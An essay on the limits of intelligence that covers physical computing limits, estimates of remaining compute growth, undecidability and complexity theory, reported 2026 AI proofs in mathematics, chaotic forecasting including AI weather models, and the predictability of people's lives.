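Brains deal with delays by splitting up the work. Fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement by themselves, and slower ones take over when needed. Sandberg suggested that much larger minds could add more levels to this hierarchy, and sketched a planet-sized example called Zeus, a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Its processors form a layer about 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and the connections between them fill the interior. Each processor is 0.3 millimetres across and takes a step every trillionth of a second.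 Together they could do up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second. But a signal would take 60 milliseconds to cross Zeus, long enough for each processor to take 60 billion steps. If one step felt like a second, a message to the other side would seem to take about 1,900 years. Zeus might be better described as a civilisation than as a mind, in which case it wouldn't meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence.

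Heat also limits size, because a sphere's volume grows faster than the surface that cools it. Sandberg's later post assumes a processor that gives off 100 watts per cubic centimetre and cools only by radiating from its surface. A solid ball of such processors would melt if its radius exceeded about 29 centimetres. At the brain's power density, the radius could reach about 2 kilometres. Pumped coolant allows larger machines, but the pipes take up space and lengthen signal delays. Zeus avoids the problem by running at 4 kelvin and erasing only about one bit for every 40 million billion operations.

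### How far AI is from the limits

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much effective compute could still grow, setting aside regulation, cost and other human constraints. The estimate does not cover how fast AI might reach the limits.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
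| Software | about 12 (range 9 to 15) | Comparison with human learning, plus expert guesses |
| Chip technology | 2 to about 6 | Limits of present transistors, then Landauer's bound |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | More of the world's energy for AI, and more solar power |
| Chip production in space | about 9 more | The sun's whole output |

With the higher figure for chips, the total is about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the sun's whole output. If chips never move beyond the present kind of transistor, the total on Earth is about 19.

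For software, Forethought started from an estimate that a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning, or 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for about 30 years. Before GPT-6 existed, Forethought guessed that OpenAI would need 10²⁹ FLOP to train it. If FLOP in GPT-6 and in a brain are comparable, people learn about five orders of magnitude more efficiently. Forethought then added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain, a range from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The brain leaves room for improvement because people spend little of their lives in focused study and could learn from better material. Brains also had to evolve to survive in a body, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning algorithm.

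This is the weakest of the estimates. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP a second instead of 10¹⁵, the first gap shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three, and if it does 10¹³, the gap grows to seven. The rest of the estimate is mostly opinion. In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson said the method was to interview people about possible improvements beyond the brain and ask others to review the results, and called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative". The range is also very wide. At Sharma's rate of 10¹² FLOP per joule, a one-kilowatt chip does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. If software were 9 orders of magnitude more efficient, that chip could repeat a 10²⁹-FLOP training run in about 28 hours. At 15 orders of magnitude, it would take a tenth of a second.

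The chip estimates have a firmer basis. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) analysed the energy that current transistor technology loses in wires and switching, and found that efficiency could improve about 200-fold, or roughly two orders of magnitude. To get the higher figure, Forethought used Landauer's bound of about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one loses at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10¹³ that Forethought took as the current level. Reversible computing could go further, but nobody knows how to build chips that come close to even the ordinary bound. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes such limits as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current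 hardware.

For chip production, Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. It also estimated that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these give a 300,000-fold increase. The assumptions are extreme. World energy use is about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so a 3,000-fold increase would mean capturing about a third of the sunlight that strikes the planet. Collecting the sun's entire output would add roughly another factor of a billion and require surrounding the sun with solar collectors.

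### What a factor of ten buys

We can't work out from these estimates how much more capable AI would become. Genewein and colleagues consider two possibilities. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, an increase of 23 orders of magnitude would produce only 23 such gains. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, the same increase would multiply it by 10²³. They think a definitive answer is impossible. We also can't tell from the physical limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, for example, and some problems would remain unsolvable with any amount of computing.

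Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, about what a million-fold increase might make possible. There could be a thousand times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra copies would account for half of the six orders of magnitude. In Davidson and Houlden's illustration, each copy would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

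How much extra computing helps also depends on the method. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks every possible line of play needs about 35 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. Forethought allows for 11 orders of magnitude more computing from better and more numerous chips on Earth, which would let this program look only about seven moves further, counting both players' moves. A program that skips lines it can prove are irrelevant can gain about as much without any new hardware.

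## What the theory of computation rules out for any mind

More computing helps with most problems, though very slowly with some, as with blind search in chess. It doesn't help at all with a few others. In the 1930s logicians proved that no step-by-step procedure can solve them, whether a person, a data centre or a planet-sized computer carries it out. These are the clearest natural limits on intelligence because they don't depend on energy or materials, and they apply to any mind whose thinking a computer could in principle reproduce.

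### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, but one that counts upwards from ten until it reaches zero never does. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose a program H could take the text of any program and an input, and always correctly output whether that program "stops" or "runs forever" on that input. We could then use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Now run D on its own text. D does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it, so H is wrong either way and can't exist.

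The proof doesn't depend on how fast H is, how much memory it has or who wrote it. But the proof only rules out a method that works for every program. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it that long.

A general method would have been very useful, because many mathematical questions can be restated as questions about whether a program halts. For example, a short program can check whole numbers one after another for a violation of the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it finds one. For more than 160 years nobody knew whether such a program would ever stop, and H would have settled the question.

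### Unprovable truths and shortest descriptions

Kurt Gödel had proved a related limit in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of deduction precise enough for a machine to check every step. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers.

Any system that proves only true statements will fail to prove, for some programs that run forever, that they never stop. Suppose a system did contain such a proof for every program that runs forever. We could then take any program, run it, and at the same time go through all possible proofs in order of length. Eventually, either the program would stop or we would find a proof that it never does. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

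Mathematicians can respond to Gödel's theorem by adopting more axioms. The stronger system proves more but leaves other truths unproved. So the theorem doesn't set a highest level of mathematical ability, although it means nobody can finish mathematics.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits machines but not people. They claimed that a human mathematician can see that a system's rules are consistent, which the system itself cannot prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarised the usual objections in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Mathematicians such as Gottlob Frege have been wrong about whether their systems were consistent. And if we allow a computer to make occasional mistakes, as we allow people to, the theorem no longer restricts what it can output.

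Explanations have a similar limit. The K in Legg and Hutter's measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

No program can compute this quantity for every string. If one could, we could write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity above a million bits. That program might be ten thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print.

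Finding a short program for some data is a lot like finding a good theory of it. A mind can keep finding shorter descriptions, but it has no general way to know that it has found the shortest. Nearly all strings have no short description. Fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs. Yet the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that a given formal system cannot prove that any particular string beyond a certain length is incompressible.

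### Why strong predictors must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) used a version of Turing's trick to find out how simple a powerful learning program could be. The program sees the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next digit. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes for good. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data.

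Every predictor fails on some sequence. To construct one, work out what the predictor will guess at each step and write down the opposite. For example, take a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last digit it saw. It gets every digit of 101010… wrong. The program that generates the bad sequence is just the predictor plus a few instructions for flipping a digit, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly n bits itself, or more. No short, elegant program can learn everything. (AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter defined, escapes this only because no computer can run it.)

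Legg also showed that a suitable predictor exists for every n. The predictor stores the number of programs up to n bits long that go on producing digits forever. It runs all programs up to n bits long side by side, waits until the stored number of them have produced enough digits, and copies one that agrees with the data so far. Nobody has a general method for working out the stored number, since such a method would again solve the halting problem.

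Beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that a particular predictor works. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, and then print the predictor. But a predictor that powerful has to be complex, so no short program can print it. Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, such proofs become impossible at a complexity of around 1,000 bits, about as much information as a sentence or two of plain text. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. AI developers now work this way, training networks with billions of parameters and then testing what they can do.

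But I don't think the theorem explains why they do. The sequences that need complex predictors are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg proved that one simple predictor can learn any sequence whose first n digits some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. It does this by running every short program for long enough. So for any sequence that a real process could generate, the obstacle is the predictor's running time.

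The flipping trick still works when predictors have limited time, because flipping a digit takes almost no computation. Someone with an exact copy of an AI system and slightly more computing power could always do the opposite of what the system predicts, however intelligent it is.

### Problems that take too long

Most problems people want to solve are computable, but many would take far too long. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as n². Aaronson compares the gap between polynomial and exponential growth to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. For a problem of size 100, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

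Trying every possible encryption key shows how quickly the energy needed for an exponential search grows. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. The sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules in a year. At 3 kelvin, the Landauer minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules for each bit erased, so a year of the sun's output could power about 2¹⁸⁸ erasures. Even if testing a key took only one erasure, testing them all would take the sun's entire output for 2⁶⁸ years, about 20 billion times the age of the universe. A hundred billion suns shining for five billion years would supply just about enough energy. If the key were ten bits longer, the search would need about a thousand times as many suns.

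A perfectly reversible computer wouldn't be subject to the Landauer minimum, and a quantum computer could search 2²⁵⁶ keys in about 2¹²⁸ steps. But a 512-bit key would cancel out that quantum advantage, and using the longer key would take its owner almost no extra computation.

In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Gödel raised the same issue for proofs. He considered the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always do this by trying every string of up to n symbols. But if n is 1,000, there are at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer finishes. Gödel saw no reason why a machine would have to try them all. If it could find such proofs in time proportional to n or n², it could replace mathematicians on yes-or-no questions, despite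 what he and Turing had proved.

This is now known as the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Checking a completed Sudoku is easy, but solving a large one seems to be much harder. If P equals NP, every problem with easily checked solutions is also fairly easy to solve. Aaronson reported in 2011 that essentially all complexity theorists assumed that P and NP differ, though nobody could prove it. Many problems in NP, including Sudoku on boards of any size, are NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for everything in NP.

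Some problems provably take exponential time to solve. For example, the time needed to work out who wins from a given position in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. But this theorem is about boards of every size, so we can't infer from it how hard it is to play well on the usual 64 squares.

### When blind search is unnecessary

Most problems have more structure than an encryption key. Suppose you have to put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes, with at most one pigeon in each. There are 10³⁰⁰³ ways to assign pigeons to holes, but you don't need to try any of them to know the task is impossible, because there are more pigeons than holes. Aaronson pointed out that the standard logic programs of 2011 would not detect this and would keep trying arrangements for an exponential number of steps.

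An answer close to the best one is also often good enough. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, and no known method does this efficiently in every case. But according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities by 2007 that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. They have also found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 cities, where the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits.

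Random guessing can also replace exhaustive search. If one candidate in a million is a solution, guessing takes about a million tries on average, however many candidates there are. Programs that check whether a large number is prime often use repeated random tests. Each test detects a number that isn't prime at least three times out of four, so the chance of missing one after 50 tests is less than 1 in 10³⁰. Gwern notes that a cosmic ray is more likely to cause a computer error than such methods are to give a wrong answer.

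AI systems can find structure as well. Seven colours are enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour, and in 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four are not. His proof used a network of 1,581 points, which others later reduced to 509. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that five colours aren't enough either. It showed that any colouring with five colours would give rise to a more regular kind of colouring, and that no colouring of this kind exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, first assumed that the model had instead searched cleverly for a larger network.

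The fact that some problems take exponential time to solve doesn't imply a low limit on AI. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, people who work on them need never fear for their jobs. Gwern replied that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and machines beat us at both. Gwern also quoted Aaronson's point that P ≠ NP would restrict human brains as much as computers. To defeat us, robots would only need better heuristics than the ones evolution gave us, not an efficient way to solve every problem in NP.

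*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. This seems too strong, because as far as anyone knows, a well-chosen encryption key has no structure to exploit, so even a superintelligence might have to steal it. Having to steal the key would be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency gets round encryption, such as intercepting computers in the post and planting flaws in software.

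### Open problems and proven limits

People can easily mistake an unsolved problem for an unsolvable one. In October and November 2026, AI solved several famous problems that had been open for decades.

3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition has three parts, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit on how fast any algorithm could solve it. Their exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is a fixed number above zero. Researchers derived many other lower bounds from this hypothesis.

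In late October OpenAI published a proof by its model that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic followed with its own. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, ignoring a polynomial factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. The running time is still far from polynomial, so the result doesn't establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) explained.

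The refutation doesn't make any real search faster either. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every case on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

In November OpenAI released solutions to two mathematical problems. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best solution under constraints that are all simple sums, such as finding the cheapest diet with enough of each nutrient. The constraints enclose a region with flat faces, called a polyhedron, and if there is a best solution, there is normally one at a corner. The classic simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner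 until it reaches a best solution.

Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough for such a walk on a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions. They are enough for a cube, which has six faces in three dimensions, because three edges can connect any corner to any other. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a counterexample that needs 5% more. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial in n and d is always enough, remained open, and OpenAI's model has now disproved it. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, described this as one of many AI results on questions he had posed or studied.

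The disproof establishes a new limit: a method that only walks along edges from its starting corner will sometimes need more than polynomially many steps. But OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning an efficient one whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. So the limit applies only to methods that walk along edges, and linear programming can still be solved efficiently.

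On 20 November, in the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 21 November, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had accepted it.

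| Statement | Before October 2026 | After November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No program solves the halting problem | Proved in 1936 | Unchanged |
| Consistent systems of arithmetic leave truths unproved | Proved in 1931 | Unchanged |
| The exponential time hypothesis | Unproved, widely used | False |
| The polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Open | False |
| Linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm | Open | True |
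| The Riemann hypothesis | Open | True |
| P differs from NP | Unproved, widely assumed | Not settled by these results |

None of this brought anyone closer to solving the halting problem. We now know that the program searching for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis will never stop, but Turing's theorem never ruled out settling a single case. The theorem is proven, so no amount of intelligence can overturn it. A conjectured limit is much less secure, even if experts have relied on it for decades, so when someone says that mathematics will hold AI back, it matters a lot which kind of limit they mean.

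### Whether some truths are closed to us

The proven limits apply to people and machines alike. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch draws a much stronger conclusion from a similar idea. He argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand, and so "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". In his view, machines could think faster, use more working memory and take over routine work, but they could never use a concept or argument that humans are inherently incapable of understanding.

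Above a fairly low threshold, any computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. In an old blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson used this universality to question the idea that future AI might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He argued that even if someone thought ten thousand times faster than us, we could still understand the history they made by replaying it in "extreme slow motion".

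When a reader defended Deutsch's argument in the comments under the mathematician Olle Häggström's *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), Häggström replied that by the same reasoning nobody could lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since we are all universal explainers. This is a bit unfair, because Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand, and a beaten player may well understand the winning moves afterwards. But Deutsch also wrote that people and AIs will be equal "in every important sense", and a difference that let machines defeat people in a war would surely be important.

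A deeper problem is that universality ignores time and memory. Aaronson illustrates this with a lookup table. Suppose two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits in a conversation. A finite table could then list every possible partial conversation, with a suitable reply to each. The table would be far too big for the observable universe, but in computability theory it is as legitimate as a brain. Since the theory doesn't distinguish a brain from this table, we shouldn't expect it to distinguish a human from a superintelligence.

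The same goes for simulating a faster mind by hand. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain. If so, someone doing one operation a second with pencil and paper would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the brain's activity. Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but most of that understanding would be in the notebooks.

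The Riemann hypothesis has been proved, but nobody can yet explain why it is true. A person could check any single line of the proof. However, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take more than 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

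Deutsch could reply that someone will eventually find a shorter explanation. This often happens. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation of the exponential time hypothesis only a month after the first ones. But it can't always happen. Suppose a formula gave, for each provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. We could then find out whether a given statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length, but Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can do this. So whatever formula we choose, the shortest proofs of some provable statements are longer than the maximum it gives. Stronger axioms can shorten some of these proofs, but the same argument then applies to the stronger system.

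Some truths are therefore out of reach for any mind with a limited life and memory, at least if understanding them means following a proof. A mind with more time and memory can reach some that we can't. This is a difference of degree, as Deutsch maintains, but for someone with 80 years to live, the practical effect may be the same as that of a difference in kind.

### McGinn's cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn defends a stronger kind of closure. In 1989 he argued that a mind may be unable to form the concepts needed to grasp some truth, however long it thinks, and that the link between brain and consciousness may be closed to us in this way. His later essay *Limits of Intelligence* argues that even if we learned everything about a bat's brain, we could not work out what the world is like for the bat without having its experiences.

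We can't easily test whether any truths are closed to us in this way, because nobody can give an example and explain it. If the bat is an example, it shows a limit on one kind of mind, and McGinn allows that someone could overcome that limit by acquiring the right experiences. Engineers can add a sense to a machine much more easily than to a person, so if McGinn is right, machines may have an advantage over us that has nothing to do with speed.

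Knowing the rules of a system is very different from knowing what follows from them. McGinn doesn't expect anyone to be vastly more intelligent than we are, and guesses that people are about nine tenths of the way to the maximum. The essay compares reality to checkers, where "once you know the rules there is nowhere else to go". But checkers is a poor example, because it has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and people knew the rules for centuries before a computer team proved in 2007, after 18 years of work, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. McGinn also doubts that aliens could be much better than us at logic. But the Riemann hypothesis followed from axioms that mathematicians had accepted for about a century, and none of them managed to derive it unaided. And by Gödel's theorem, no set of rules is enough for the whole of arithmetic.

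### What speed and memory alone would add

If Deutsch is right, machines could only ever exceed us in speed and memory. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) imagined an exact simulation of Albert Einstein running a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. It would do a thousand years of thinking in a year, and it could work with thousands of copies of itself and of other great minds.

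Pinker objected that a constant speed-up is of little use against an exponential problem, and the number of possible scientific theories surely grows exponentially with their complexity. A thousandfold speed-up lets a blind search handle only ten more bits. Aaronson answered that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, so its search would never be blind. I think Aaronson is right. A thousand extra years would greatly help a physicist who usually knows where to look, even though they would barely help someone guessing encryption keys. Pinker's more serious objection is that scientists have to wait for experiments however fast they think, though this matters less in mathematics, which doesn't need experiments.

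Deutsch's list also leaves out differences in the programs that minds run. Carlsen's brain is not obviously faster or larger than other people's, but it has learned a much better program for playing chess. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson described a superintelligence as being as far beyond von Neumann in insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person, and saw no reason to think that evolution had come anywhere near the physical limit. Perhaps we could learn the better program too, as Deutsch might say, but most people couldn't learn to play like Carlsen in a lifetime.

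A mind could become what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence just by running faster, without a better program. At ten thousand times our pace, it would do about 27 years of thinking in a day. We might be able to understand every step, but following that day's thinking would take us about 27 years, and by then the machine would have done another 270,000 years' worth.

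## How far any mind could predict the world

However fast a mind thinks, it can't predict the future well if it knows too little about the present. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so was uncertain of nothing. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson argue that no real superintelligence could be like this, because in many systems tiny gaps in knowledge lead to large errors in prediction. They think a superintelligence would have little room to do better than people at some predictions because these are too hard for anyone, whereas noughts and crosses leaves no room because it is so easy.

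### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If the error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it reaches e × 2^(t/d) after t days. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, which happens after

T = d × log₂(E/e) days.

Measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast horizon by about ten times the time errors take to double, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If errors double every day, that adds about ten days. Adding another ten days would take measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. Extra computing power helps only until the calculation is as accurate as the measurements.

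Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked through an example in which a ball bounces between three round disks on a frictionless table. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres and is 5 centimetres from the next. If the ball's path is off by x centimetres, it hits the first disk at a different point, where the surface is turned by at least x/2 radians. Reflection doubles that angle to at least x, so after travelling 5 centimetres to the next disk, the ball is off by at least 5x. Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is enough to miss a disk. If the starting error is a thousand times larger, the prediction fails after about eight bounces.

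Heninger argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the pinball more precisely than the width of an atom. A pinball is heavy enough, though, that the principle alone would let someone place an 80-gram steel ball to within roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. That is ten million times more precise, but it would add only ten bounces to the prediction.

A chaotic system can still be predictable in some ways. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July ten years from now, but weather records give a good idea of how likely it is. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably, so past records can't be used to estimate probabilities either.

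### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have believed since the 1960s that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. The number came from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit, now known as the butterfly effect. Small eddies in the air change faster than large ones, so an error in a small eddy grows faster than an error in a storm system. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast horizon by less than the one before. If the first adds a week, the next half a week, the next a quarter of a week, and so on, the total never exceeds two weeks, however many follow. This limit is stricter than the formula above, which allows the horizon to grow without bound, though slowly.

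Work with AI weather models has made this less clear. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. Repeating this many times cut the ten-day error by 86% on average. In 61 of the cases, which they optimised over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere.

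Vonich and Hakim found these starting states only because they already knew what the weather had done, and they leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a real forecast. Some of the changes seem to have corrected faults in GraphCast, not in the measurements. When they put the same starting states into Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Still, they argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for a month.

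AI weather models hardly show the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four leading models that produce a range of possible forecasts also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced the slow error growth to training data that leave out small, fast movements of the air. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its small errors grew slowly. The version with one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere, with small errors growing quickly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The 24-hour version had learned the average effect of small eddies on large weather systems without the fast-growing errors that come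 with simulating each eddy.

So a month of skill in GraphCast may partly reflect how smooth the model is. The two-week limit looks less secure than it did, but it hasn't been disproved. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an older estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but AI models now do it with about 40 years. The estimate applied only to forecasting by finding a past day very similar to today, and neural networks don't need such a match.

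### Predicting people's lives

We have no equations for a human life, so researchers have to measure how predictable one is by trying to predict it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest such attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families who had a child around 2000. The teams had 12,942 variables about each family from the child's birth to age nine. They also had six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit, whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training.

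Salganik and colleagues scored the entries by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for predicting every outcome exactly. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables, and the teams' predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth.

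Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, tested whether the organisers had picked six unusually difficult outcomes by trying to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the child's height (R² of 0.62) and the household's income (0.53), which depend heavily on their values a few years earlier.

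For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to investigate whether the missing information existed somewhere in the world or whether nothing at age nine determined the outcome. They divide the average squared error into irreducible error and learning error. Suppose two children have identical survey answers, but one has an average grade of 2.0 and the other 4.0. The best single prediction is 3.0, which has an average squared error of 1. This is the irreducible error. An algorithm that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 1.25. The extra 0.25 is learning error, which a better algorithm or data from more families could remove.

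"Irreducible" here only means irreducible with those survey answers. A girl called Lola did much better than predicted. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble, and the survey could have included a question about neighbours but didn't. Another girl, Hennessey, had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest option available, when the two were physically fighting. No survey at age nine could have recorded that Bella's father would die unexpectedly before she was 15, or that Charles's grades would collapse in the term when he took his online classes in the basement and played video games.

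The low scores therefore come from both missing data and later events, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), Lundberg and colleagues explain that data on more families would reduce only the learning error, while more questions would reduce the irreducible error but could make learning harder. Even 12,942 yes-or-no questions allow 2¹²⁹⁴² different sets of answers, so hardly any two families would match. A superintelligence might need fewer examples because it understood people better. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists poor scientific understanding as one possible explanation for the low scores, alongside small samples and inherent unpredictability. And Cantrell and colleagues tested standard statistical tools, not the strongest AI of 2026. But better understanding at age nine would hardly have helped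 anyone foresee Charles's move to the basement.

### Why some questions need experiments

Even unlimited records of the past can leave the causes of events unclear. Suppose that in a town 40% of people sleep badly and feel anxious, 40% do neither, 10% only sleep badly and 10% only feel anxious. Bad sleep might cause anxiety, anxiety might cause bad sleep, or something else might cause both. All three explanations fit these percentages exactly, and asking a million more people won't help if the percentages stay the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out mathematically when such data can settle a causal question.

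An experiment can show whether bad sleep causes anxiety or anxiety causes bad sleep. If bad sleep is the cause, helping everyone sleep well should cut the share of anxious people from 50% to 20%, the rate among those who already sleep well. If anxiety is the cause, the share should stay at 50%. There are often other clues, such as which problem came first, and a clever mind would notice more of them. But Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, argues that a superintelligence sealed in a room with all of humanity's data would still eventually have to leave the room and experiment.

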